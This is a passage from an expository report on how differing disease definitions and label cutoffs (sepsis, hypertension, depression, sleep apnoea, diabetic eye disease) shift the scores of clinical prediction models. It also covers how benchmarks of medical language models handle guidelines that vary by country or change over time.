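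## What happens when one model is scored under several definitions?

Researchers have studied this most closely for sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* points out that no single test confirms sepsis. Doctors and researchers therefore rely on checklists of vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. A computer can apply several official checklists to ordinary hospital records, so anyone with the records and a model's risk scores can evaluate the same predictions under each checklist.

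### Sepsis definitions differ in more than their cutoffs

A consensus conference in 1991 defined sepsis as a presumed infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation: an abnormal temperature, a fast heart rate, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. These signs also appear in many people without an infection. A second conference in 2001 added further symptoms and signs of organ failure, and researchers call the result Sepsis-2. The current international definition, Sepsis-3, dates from 2016 and requires a suspected infection plus a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades each of six organ systems from 0 to 4.

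Two US agencies have their own definitions of sepsis. The agency that runs Medicare uses SEP-1 to judge the quality of hospital care, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) to track sepsis nationwide.

| Definition | Main use | What makes a patient a case | When sepsis begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | Suspected infection and a SOFA rise of two points | First qualifying blood culture or antibiotic |
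| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Two or more signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction | When those signs and organ dysfunction are both present |
| ASE | Public health surveillance | Sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | First qualifying culture, antibiotic or organ dysfunction |

Sepsis definitions such as Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 differ in their components and timing as well as their cutoffs. Replacing Sepsis-3 with SEP-1 can therefore add some patients, remove others and change the recorded onset time for the rest, whereas lowering the blood pressure cutoff for hypertension only adds cases.

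Treatment decisions also affect the labels. According to *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, the ASE uses the treatments a patient received to detect circulatory or lung failure. Two equally ill patients could therefore get different labels if doctors put only one of them on a ventilator.

Researchers often adapt the official definitions. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026), which introduces a dataset of injured patients, uses a version designed for trauma because Sepsis-3 does not fully account for how these patients differ from others. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies of models for intensive care. Twelve used some form of Sepsis-2, nine used Sepsis-3 and one used labels from intensive care clinicians. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 3.3% to 63.6%, partly because some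 researchers had left out many patients without sepsis to balance their data. Moor and colleagues judged the studies too varied to combine.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) combined results from 98 models in 36 studies. The average AUROC was 0.87 overall and 0.93 where labels came from diagnosis codes. But the models, hospitals and patients also differed, so the definition may not explain the 0.06 gap. Measuring the definition's effect requires scoring the same model on the same patients under each definition.

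### One hospital model under three definitions

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored a model from Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, under several definitions of sepsis. It may be the most widely used machine learning model in health care. As of May 2025, Epic reported that 125 organisations were running the first version and 78 the second.

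Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on about 250,000 earlier visits with Sepsis-3 labels, then tested it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The test covered 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. The model gave every adult in the hospitals a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the model could not influence the treatment it was meant to predict.

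The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages a model's positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. The table also gives the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. The positive predictive values and warning times were measured at the operating point that best balanced sensitivity and specificity under each definition.

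| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Prevalence | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC as a multiple of prevalence | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Which definition makes the model look best depends on the metric. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC and the longest warning, while Sepsis-3 gives the highest AUPRC and positive predictive value and the smallest calibration error. Sepsis-3's AUPRC is higher partly because it labels more patients as cases. SEP-1 gives the highest AUPRC when the score is expressed as a multiple of what random guessing would achieve.

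The choice of definition also affects how useful the alerts seem. A nurse who checked every flagged patient would see about nine patients for each true case under Sepsis-3, 15 under SEP-1 and 17 under the ASE.

The model's AUROC is five points higher under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on, possibly in part because sepsis starts later under SEP-1. The median case began 1.7 hours after arrival under the ASE, 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3 and 5.8 hours under SEP-1, and AUROC rises in the same order. For each visit, Dutta and colleagues used the highest risk score before sepsis began, or before discharge if it never did. At one score every 15 minutes, a typical case has about seven scores under the ASE and 23 under SEP-1, so the model has more chances to give a SEP-1 case a high score. Dutta and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the patients who count as cases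 also differ between definitions.

The gap in AUROC between definitions depends on which patients are included. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Of these 135,163 visits, 374 count as sepsis under Sepsis-3, 44 under SEP-1 and six under the ASE, which requires sustained antibiotics. Most patients who go home are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis, so including them raises AUROC. Among emergency patients who were admitted, AUROC was 0.75 under Sepsis-3, 0.84 under SEP-1 and 0.69 under the ASE. The gap between the highest and lowest was 0.15, compared with 0.09 for all visits.

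Changing which predictions are scored can raise one metric and lower another. Doctors commonly order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first such order, AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

These results make it risky to compare models across papers. Dutta and colleagues cite three evaluations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, with AUROCs of 0.63 under a definition based on SEP-1, 0.83 with diagnosis codes and 0.77 under Sepsis-3. The Sepsis-3 evaluation also tested the second version, which scored 0.90, a gain of 0.13. Comparing that 0.90 with the 0.63 from another hospital would suggest a gain of 0.27, about twice as large.

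### Three kinds of model and three starting times

Dutta and colleagues' three definitions differ in several ways at once. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) kept to Sepsis-3 and varied only when sepsis is said to begin, which the definition does not specify. Some researchers use the time when the organs deteriorate, some use the time when doctors suspect an infection, and others use whichever comes first.

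Cohen and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. They compared three kinds of model: boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees; a neural network designed for sequences; and a survival model, which estimates how risk changes over time. They trained each kind to predict sepsis six hours ahead, with a separate model for each of the three starting times, for a total of nine models.

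They also excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care. Definitions that place the start of sepsis earlier exclude more patients, so each definition left a different group to test. To separate the effect of the definition from that of the exclusions, they repeated the comparison with the strictest exclusions applied to every definition. The table gives AUROC from the main analysis, with results from the repeated comparison in parentheses.

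| Sepsis begins when | Boosted trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs deteriorate | 0.832 (0.832) | 0.805 (0.796) | 0.799 (0.785) |
| Doctors suspect infection | 0.869 (0.851) | 0.856 (0.805) | 0.844 (0.795) |
| Either happens first | 0.829 (0.829) | 0.793 (0.793) | 0.780 (0.780) |

Cohen and colleagues report that scores in the main analysis varied by 0 to 6 points between definitions and by 1 to 5 points between models. The boosted trees were the best model under every definition, and the survival model was the worst. But the boosted trees scored 0.829 under the "either happens first" rule, lower than the survival model's 0.844 under the "suspected infection" rule. If two papers had each reported one of these results, a reader could have concluded that the survival model was better.

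The common exclusions remove most of this effect. With them, the neural network's scores vary by 1.2 points between definitions instead of 6.3, and the boosted trees' lowest score (0.829) is higher than the survival model's highest (0.795). The gap between the best and worst models is about five points under each definition, so the choice of model matters more than the choice of starting time. Much of the apparent effect of the definition came from which patients it left in the test. A reader comparing published papers would still see the full effect, because researchers who choose a different starting time usually test different patients too.

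Cohen and colleagues also varied the period around a suspected infection in which they looked for organ deterioration. This changed the number of patients considerably but had little effect on AUROC.

### Models that relearn the rule

A model can also score well by learning the definition behind its labels. SOFA grades the liver using only bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears from the blood. The grade is 0 up to 1.2 mg/dL, 1 up to 1.9, 2 up to 5.9, 3 up to 11.9 and 4 above that. A model that receives bilirubin as an input only needs to learn these four cutoffs to predict the liver grade.

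Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, demonstrated the problem with records from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They used a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input, so they could inspect what it had learned. Using four blood measurements other than bilirubin, the model explained 26% of the variation in liver grades. When they added bilirubin, it explained 100%. The curves for the other four went flat, and the bilirubin curve had steps at the official cutoffs.

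The researchers found the same pattern for Sepsis-3. The share of variation explained rose from 6% to 98% when the model's inputs also included whether doctors suspected an infection. In this dataset, all but 522 of the 28,122 observations with a suspected infection also met the SOFA condition, so suspicion alone almost reproduced the label.

A neural network with 43 inputs, including bilirubin, predicted the liver grade correctly 97% of the time. A network trained without bilirubin was right 76% of the time, about as often as it would have been by predicting grade 0 for everyone.

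Hagmann and colleagues accept bilirubin as a legitimate input, since doctors use it to diagnose patients, but they object to using it both as an input and to create the label. A hospital that has the bilirubin result can apply the SOFA rule directly and does not need a model. If the result is missing, the model is of little use because it has learned little beyond that rule. The models in their experiments predicted a patient's current state, but they expect the same problem in forecasting, because a measurement taken now often resembles the next one. They suggest either leaving the defining measurements out of the inputs or predicting their future values and then applying the definition.

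A model's score is also most sensitive to the label cutoff when the model has relearned the rule used to assign the labels. A model that receives cuff readings and learns from US hypertension labels will label nearly everyone between the US and European cutoffs as hypertensive. Switching to the European answer key would therefore lower its accuracy by nearly that group's share of the people tested.

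Hossain and colleagues measured how much a model's scores for diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease rise when it is given the inputs that define the labels. Their labels for diabetes and hypertension, from a US national health survey, combine reported diagnoses, medication and measurements above a threshold. In the main test, their model CardioMeta predicted diabetes without HbA1c, fasting glucose or diabetes medication; hypertension without blood pressure readings or blood pressure drugs; and cardiovascular disease without any history of the disease. They then restored these inputs and repeated the test.

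Adding the defining inputs raised CardioMeta's average AUROC over the three conditions from 0.839 to 0.899. Six other models gained between 6.4 and 7.2 points. Without these inputs, the best and worst of the seven models were three points apart, so whether a paper includes them can matter more than which model it uses. Hossain and colleagues do not report the gain for each condition, but CardioMeta's AUROC without the defining inputs was 0.854 for diabetes and 0.846 for hypertension.

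The gain is smaller than Hagmann and colleagues' results would suggest. A model whose inputs include every part of a definition should be able to reproduce the label almost perfectly, but none of these models exceeded 0.902. Some of the information behind the labels may have been missing from the inputs, in which case the inflation could be larger than the six or seven points seen here.

### When only a number changes

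Depression questionnaires allow a simpler test because researchers can move the cutoff on a single score without changing anything else in the definition. The PHQ-9 rates how often a person has had each of nine symptoms, for a total score from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression.

In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) tested a model that estimates this score from a person's words and voice. They used 2,007 recorded calls between members of a US health plan and case managers, and removed the part of each call in which the case manager read out the questionnaire. They used the PHQ-8, the version of the questionnaire without the question about self-harm.

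AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 at all four cutoffs, even though the cutoffs divide the callers very differently. In the 671 calls the developers kept for the final test, the average score was 10.9, with a standard deviation of 6.0. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, about 86% of callers would count as cases at a cutoff of 5 and about 8% at a cutoff of 20. The model's maker, Ellipsis Health, took part in the study.

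A model can have a stable AUROC and still score individuals inaccurately. In the final test, its estimates were off by about four points on average, almost the width of a severity category. Someone with a true score of 11 could easily be placed below a cutoff of 10.

Some evidence supports the usual cutoff of 10. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites an analysis of 44,503 people that compared cutoffs from 5 to 15 with diagnostic interviews. A cutoff of 10 gave the highest combined sensitivity and specificity, at 85% each. But this sum weights the two equally, so a clinic that worries more about missed cases could reasonably choose a lower cutoff.

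*Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that looks for depressive symptoms in patients with a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The researchers set the cutoff score at 5, and 39.8% of patients counted as cases. They could not test the model at a cutoff of 10 because only three patients in the group used to build it scored that high.

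In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during sleep. Doctors count these events per hour and diagnose mild apnoea from 5, moderate from 15 and severe from 30. *Sleep-disordered breathing and metabolic syndrome across gender, age, and sleep subtypes* describes a test of a palm-worn monitor in 196 people. When the diagnostic cutoff rose from 5 to 15 events per hour, the monitor's specificity increased from 77% to 89%, its sensitivity fell from 93% to 92%, and its AUROC stayed at 0.95.

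Sleep specialists also disagree about which shallow breaths to count. One rule counts an episode if blood oxygen drops by at least 3% or the sleeper briefly wakes, while another requires a drop of at least 4%, whether or not the sleeper wakes. Changing the rule can make the same software look less accurate. In *Agreement between automated and manual scoring*, software found an average of 23.5 events per hour in 1,026 patients. Manual scorers found 29.7 by the standard rule and 33.1 by a broader one, so the software's shortfall grew from 6.2 events per hour to 9.6.

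*Polysomnography validation of SANSA to detect obstructive sleep apnea* (Goldstein, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) tested a chest patch on 340 people during a night in a sleep laboratory. It compared the patch and the scorers at each local clinic with the consensus of three independent scorers. The table shows how often each matched the consensus diagnosis.

| Events per hour needed for diagnosis | Patch, 3% rule | Local scorers, 3% rule | Patch, 4% rule | Local scorers, 4% rule |
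|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 83% | 86% | 92% |
| 15 | 84% | 82% | 88% | 91% |
| 30 | 88% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

Under the 3% rule, the patch is slightly more accurate than the local scorers at cutoffs of 5 and 15, but eight points less accurate at 30. Under the 4% rule, it is less accurate at every cutoff. Whether the patch or the local scorers are more accurate therefore depends on the rule and, under the 3% rule, on the number of events used as the cutoff.

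This reversal is weak evidence. The patch's two-point leads are well within the margin of error, although its deficit at 30 is statistically significant. The local scorers' results also come from fewer people than the patch's, because many clinics used only one of the rules. Local scores were missing for 160 people under the 3% rule and 24 under the 4% rule. Some of the researchers worked for the patch's maker.

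In diabetic eye disease, doctors grade damage to the retina as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage), and a benchmark can set its cutoff for a positive case at any grade from mild up. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports on a Chinese screening system that found some disease in 28.8% of 40,665 people, disease that warranted referral in 24.4% and vision-threatening disease in 10.8%. If the true shares were similar, moving the cutoff from any disease to referable disease could change a model's accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points, and moving it from referable to vision-threatening disease could change it by at most 13.6. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* lists differing definitions of referable disease among the obstacles to comparing AI systems.

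Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, report that one model had the same AUROC, 0.986, for detecting mild-or-worse disease and moderate-or-worse disease in 1,958 photographs.

How the experts settled their disagreements had a larger effect. When the answer key came from three retina specialists discussing each disputed image until they agreed, sharper images appeared to raise AUROC for mild-or-worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984. When it came from the same specialists' majority vote, the gain was only about 0.01. Discussion can correct missed damage and dust spots mistaken for disease, so part of this difference came from fixable labelling errors.

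### Do rankings change as well?

Changing the definition has clearly changed scores, but there is much less evidence that it changes which model ranks first. Dutta et al. and Karlin et al. each tested only one model, so their results cannot show a change in ranking. In Cohen et al., the three models kept the same AUROC ranking under every definition, including after the common exclusions. In Krause et al., the newer model beat its predecessor whether the answer key came from discussion or a majority vote.

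Among these examples, only the sleep patch study had a ranking that reversed when the label changed, and it compared a device with people rather than two models. In Hossain and colleagues' study, a model called LightGBM replaced CardioMeta in first place, but this happened because inputs were added, and the two models' confidence intervals overlapped in both tests. These studies are examples rather than a systematic count.

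These results also do not rule out reversals that are mathematically possible when models are scored by accuracy. Cohen and colleagues retrained their models for each definition, so each model could adapt to the new labels. A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it when a guideline changes. Much of the other evidence uses AUROC, which is calculated across all operating points and so cannot show reversals caused by different operating points.

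A direct test would score the same outputs from several finished models under two label cutoffs. *Early identification of major depression risk among reproductive-age women using hormonal contraceptives* compares six algorithms on about 1,000 Ethiopian women, using a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 to define major depression. About 14% of the women are cases at that cutoff, and about a third would be at a cutoff of 5. The researchers already have each woman's questionnaire score and the six algorithms' predictions, so they could check whether the same algorithm performs best at both cutoffs.

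## How do tests of language models handle guidelines that disagree or change?

A language model can change its answer if the question includes the patient's location, whereas a model that turns a watch's pulse signal into a risk score gives the same score for the same signal everywhere. GPT-4 similarly changed its advice on growth hormone when the prompt gave it a different role. Researchers can therefore test whether a language model picks the right definition for a patient, as well as whether it agrees with one particular definition. To do this fairly, they have to specify in the question which definition they want, which is rarely done in ordinary exam questions.

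### Where the guideline hides

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 exam-style multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two editions of a guideline. Each question includes the name of the organisation and the year.

One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 24.2. Her waist measures 87 cm, her HbA1c is 7.6% and a scan shows a fatty liver. She wants to know whether she is obese. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline defined obesity as a BMI of 25 or more, so she was not obese under it. The society's 2024 guideline also considers waist size and damage to health, and the answer marked correct is that she has "clinical obesity". The test uses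 the same case twice, changing only the year in the question, and the correct option changes with it.

If the question left out the year, a model could not tell from the woman's measurements which edition the answer key is based on. Even with the year, the answer is open to some argument, because the 2024 guideline calls for a waist or body fat measurement "in addition to BMI", which a careful reader could take to mean that her BMI must still reach 25.

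The assumption is harder to spot in a question about what to do next than in one about diagnosis. A writer might describe a patient whose blood pressure averages 134/78 and mark "start lifestyle treatment for hypertension" as correct. That answer assumes the US cutoff for hypertension, even though the model is never asked to define the term.

Grading rubrics can also be based on a guideline they don't state. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. Its themes include adapting advice to local conditions and asking for missing information, so a rubric could include a criterion such as "asks which country the user lives in", but whether it does depends on the physician who wrote it.

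Rubrics of this kind also become outdated when clinical standards change, and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks written by hand are expensive to update. Some newer benchmarks work directly from guidelines, including CPGBench, which tests whether models recognise and follow them over several turns of conversation. But Bergamaschi and colleagues found little systematic testing of how models handle different editions of the same guidance.

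The 2025 physician review of MedCalc-Bench, the collection of medical calculations whose labelling mistakes were described earlier, also found questions with several defensible answers, because scoring rules vary by time and place. For example, US guidance on estimating a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke switched in 2025 from a calculator called the Pooled Cohort Equations to one called PREVENT, while British guidance uses a third, QRISK3. A question that asks only for "the ten-year risk" could therefore have three correct answers.

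### The same patient in two countries

Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested whether models adapt their answers to the patient's country, in the largest such test described here. They started from BMJ Best Practice, an online reference for doctors. It has a US edition and, for some topics, an international edition that also draws on British, European and other guidelines.

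A Gemini model compared the two editions on 82 topics. Its instructions were to ignore differences in wording, units and drug names, and to keep a difference only if doctors following the two editions would make different decisions. It then wrote a case for each difference, which gave 731 pairs. Each pair places the same patient in the United States and in another country, such as the United Kingdom, with a separate answer key for each version. The prompt always states the country.

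These patients are unusual by design. Where a difference is numerical, the instructions suggest placing the patient's result between the two thresholds, which puts every such patient in the reclassified group. The scores therefore measure how models handle disputed cases, not how often such cases arise in a clinic.

Seven Gemini models answered each case five times. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded the answers. The table gives the average share of answers that followed the relevant guidance. The last column covers a second set of 630 cases about recently updated US guidance. Some averages are calculated from the reported changes.

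| What the model received | US version | International version | Updated US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 69% | 58% | 71% |
| The case and web search results | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| The case and the correct edition | 82% | 77% | 86% |

When given only the case, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions. If the two correct answers in a pair exclude each other, a model that gives the same answer for both countries can be right at most half the time. The models averaged about 64% across both versions, so unless the grader was too lenient, they changed their answer to suit the country in many cases.

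Some of the adaptation was superficial. On international cases, models might mention the British health service or tell the patient to call 999, the British emergency number, but still apply typically American criteria. A reader in London could easily mistake such an answer for local advice.

Supplying the correct edition raised international scores by 18.9 points on average and cut the gap between the two versions from 11.1 points to 5.4. About half the gap therefore seems to come from what the models had learned or could recall. The rest is harder to explain. The models may have reverted to American practice despite having the right text, or the international cases may have been harder to answer from a long document. The gap nearly disappeared for most of the larger models.

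Giving models the wrong region's edition sharply lowered their scores on both versions, to below their scores with no guideline. Encouragingly, a model that follows whatever text it receives can also follow local guidance. But a hospital that installs a system built on another country's guidelines could get worse advice than if it had supplied none.

The researchers looked for several kinds of difference, including diagnostic thresholds, first-line drugs, dose limits and reasons for surgery, but they report a single score for all of them. The results therefore reveal less about diagnostic cutoffs than the study's size suggests. Their worked example of a regional difference is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The US edition recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for anyone with diabetes aged 40 to 75. The international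 edition follows British guidance, which recommends routinely offering one at a ten-year risk of 10% or more. Her diabetes diagnosis is the same in both editions, which differ only on when to recommend a statin.

One error on the researchers' main set of 3,200 US cases does involve a diagnostic cutoff. A woman's blood counts are still worsening 72 hours after a caesarean. Under the guideline, a decline beyond 72 hours rules out uncomplicated HELLP syndrome, a complication of pregnancy, and points to leukaemia. Gemini 3.8 Flash received this guidance with the case but diagnosed HELLP or a similar clotting disorder and did not mention leukaemia.

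The tested model misapplied a cutoff, a patient criterion or a warning against a treatment in 0.8% of its answers when it received a short extract, and in 2.0% when it received the whole guideline. These figures are approximate because a Gemini model sorted the errors without a clinician's review. They suggest that the tested model applies stated cutoffs fairly reliably, but less so when the document is long.

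The 11.1-point gap also needs confirming outside Google's models. Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers. The grader's marks matched physicians' exactly on 89% of 200 answers, but those answers came from the main set of cases. Physicians have not checked its grading of the regional or updated cases. Both editions come from one publisher and mostly reflect medicine in rich countries.

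### When the guidance changes

The 630 cases on updated guidance come from comparing US editions from December 2025 and September 2026. In the researchers' worked example, a 57-year-old man has stage 1 hypertension and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 8.4%. The older guidance recommended drugs for people like him at a risk of 10% or more, and the 2025 US guideline lowered this to 7.5%. The update also changed the risk calculator, but the old one puts his risk at 8.1%, which is also between the two thresholds. His diagnosis stays the same, but the recommended treatment changes from lifestyle changes alone to starting drugs.

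The models followed the updated guidance 71% of the time without help. Web search added only 4.6 points, because a single round of searching can miss a recent revision or return older pages alongside it. Giving the models the new edition added 15.0 points, and giving them the old one lowered scores to well below 71%.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, looked more closely at how models perform when given the new text. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to individual recommendations. For each one, the model receives the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and has to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judges whether the answer reflects the direction of the change, is clinically correct, and includes every clinically important part of the change.

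The strongest of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes, gave a clinically correct answer for 91.6% and fully applied 77.9%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, recognised 90.8% and fully applied 58.5%. A model can recognise a change without fully applying it. For example, if a guideline lowered a blood pressure cutoff only for adults under 65, a model might give the new cutoff but leave out the age limit.

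An answer can be incomplete without being harmful. Two physicians reviewed 300 answers and found that 144 did not fully apply the change. They judged 61 of these clinically incorrect, which leaves 83 that were incomplete but still compatible with the new guidance. The gap of about 20 points between recognising and fully applying a change therefore overstates how often GPT-5.6 Sol would mislead a doctor. A better measure is the share of its answers that were clinically incorrect, which was 8.4%.

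ChronoEvo sorts guideline changes into 12 types. It has 116 changes to thresholds and another 177 to diagnostic criteria, tests or strategy. In an analysis by type, Qwen3-4B fully applied 41.1% of changes in which one recommendation replaced another, the lowest rate, and 72.0% of those in which a recommendation was removed, the highest. Its rate for thresholds was between these two, and the differences among the types were not statistically significant overall.

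Old advice survived in the new answer more often when a guideline changed the strength of a recommendation, the people it covered or a procedure than when it added a new recommendation. Changes to thresholds and diagnosis showed no significant increase over new recommendations, so there is no good evidence that a changed number is especially hard for a model to incorporate once it has the new guideline. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with leftover old advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but had no clear effect on how many changes it fully applied.

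When models aren't given the guideline, they often fall back on the previous edition. On TempoMed-Bench, GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time, the superseded answer 15.1% and an invented wrong answer only 2.9%. Most of the other responses were invalid or "I don't know". Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy falls gradually as guidelines get more recent, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ends. They suggest older guidelines are better represented in the training data because people have had more time to cite them.

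When a question asked for the older edition, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. This matters to anyone using a model to interpret old records or research, since a doctor who did not diagnose the Korean woman with obesity in 2023 was following the guideline in force at the time. A set of biomedical search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on these historical questions by 14.1 percentage points, but only to 51.9%.

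In a further test, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with each guideline's old and new recommendations in every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that answered correctly would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this for only 3.6% of the guidelines, although the percentages suggest that only 55 were tested. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, agreed with both recommendations in every year for more than half of the guidelines.

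This tendency to agree complicates the results of DriftMedQA, a benchmark of 4,290 cases based on diabetes and HIV guidelines. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would endorse current advice and reject a contradictory "outdated" version. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only about 40% of the outdated advice.

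The researchers made up the outdated versions themselves, so a model that accepts one may be agreeing with a plausible falsehood rather than remembering an old guideline. Diagnostic thresholds were one of the benchmark's five kinds of change, but here too they were not the worst category. Models contradicted themselves most often over how to carry out care and which treatment to use.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tests language models on real changes in medical evidence. Its dataset, MedChangeQA, has 512 questions on which a Cochrane review, a regularly updated summary of medical research, changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help. Models must say whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient.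 Six of the eight models tested matched the old verdicts better than the new ones.

GPT-4o scored 34.1 against the old verdicts and 31.1 against the new ones, while random guessing among the three answers would score about 33. This difference is weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than it seems, because both scores are close to chance. The old verdicts were also more often "not enough information" (237 of 512, against 160 of the new ones), so a cautious model would match them more often even if its knowledge were current. Most of the questions are about whether a treatment works, and the study does not report results for diagnostic cutoffs.

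### Superseded answers and foreign answers

A model that tells a patient with a blood pressure of 134/78 that they have "prehypertension" is out of date, whether the patient lives in Chicago or Madrid. If the model says "elevated blood pressure", it may be using the ESC's current category, which would be correct for a patient in Madrid but wrong for one in Chicago. If the question doesn't say where the patient lives, the answer key has no basis for marking "elevated blood pressure" wrong.

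A grader would still need to know which guideline the model was using, because the US and European guidelines both have a category called "elevated". The US category covers systolic pressures of 120 to 129, so a model that called 134 "elevated" could be misapplying the US guideline or correctly applying the European one.

Someone who asks a medical question without giving a date almost certainly wants current guidance, but no country is an equally natural assumption, at least for a model that people use all over the world. A test can therefore fairly penalise superseded answers to undated questions, provided its builders keep the answer key up to date. It can fairly penalise answers that follow another country's guidelines only if it names a place.

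The Google study's regional cases account for this by including the country in every prompt, but the researchers did not add a country to the prompts for the 630 updated cases. The answer keys for those cases come from US editions, so unless the case itself places the patient in the United States, a model that followed another country's current guideline would lose marks as if it were out of date. But a model that relies on an old guideline needs newer information, whereas one that applies the wrong country's guideline may only need to know where the patient is.

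Measures of self-contradiction have a similar weakness. Endorsing both a guideline and the version it replaced is inconsistent if the question is about current practice. But a model that gives the threshold for hypertension as 130/80 in the United States and 140/90 under the ESC guideline is correct in both cases. A test like DriftMedQA could count these answers as a contradiction if its builders paired two current guidelines without saying where each applies.

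The two European societies have different names for a blood pressure reading of 134/78, so naming a country does not always determine the answer. A question that asks for one label would have to name the organisation, as TempoMed-Bench does.

### When the question does not say where the patient is

Real users often don't say which country they live in. Suppose someone writes that their blood pressure averages 134/78 over several visits and asks whether they have hypertension. In a conversation, the model could ask where they live. But many benchmarks allow only one reply, and a model that only asks a question gives the user no useful information.

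A better single reply would say that this is stage 1 hypertension under the US guideline and elevated blood pressure under the ESC's, and explain what follows from each. Much of the practical advice is the same, since the guidelines differ less on treatment than on diagnosis. The user would learn that the name of the condition depends on where they live and that the next step may depend more on their overall risk.

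A model can also make a reasonable guess about which country's guidelines apply and label it as a guess. Units sometimes provide a clue. A fasting glucose of 104 mg/dL suggests a laboratory in the United States, while the same result written as 5.8 mmol/L suggests one in Britain or Canada. Blood pressure units don't help, because all three countries use millimetres of mercury.

The table shows how three scoring methods would treat different replies to the blood pressure question. The first two use a single guideline, and the third is a possible rubric for questions that give no location.

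| Reply | US key | ESC key | Rubric that recognises both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stage 1 hypertension" | Correct | Wrong | Part credit |
| "Stage 1 hypertension under the US guideline" | Correct | Wrong | Most of the credit |
| "Stage 1 in the US, elevated under the ESC guideline" | Depends on the grader | Depends on the grader | Full credit |
| "Guidelines differ, so ask your doctor" | Wrong | Wrong | Little or no credit |
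| "Prehypertension" | Wrong | Wrong | No credit |

Whichever of the two labels the answer key lists, the most informative reply gives both, and its score is the least certain. A grader might accept it because it contains the expected label or reject it because it also contains the other. In a multiple-choice test, the model could give this reply only if the test writer had included it as an option.

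One objection to the third rubric is that it would encourage hedging, because developers could train a model to earn credit by adding "guidelines differ" to every answer. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a related problem in their own grading, where rubrics that penalise omissions can reward models for listing every possible test and referral.

The rubric could give credit only for specifics, such as each guideline's name, its cutoff and the category it puts this patient in. The test could also include people on whom the guidelines agree. Someone who averages 165/100 has hypertension under both, so a reply that calls the diagnosis disputed should lose points.

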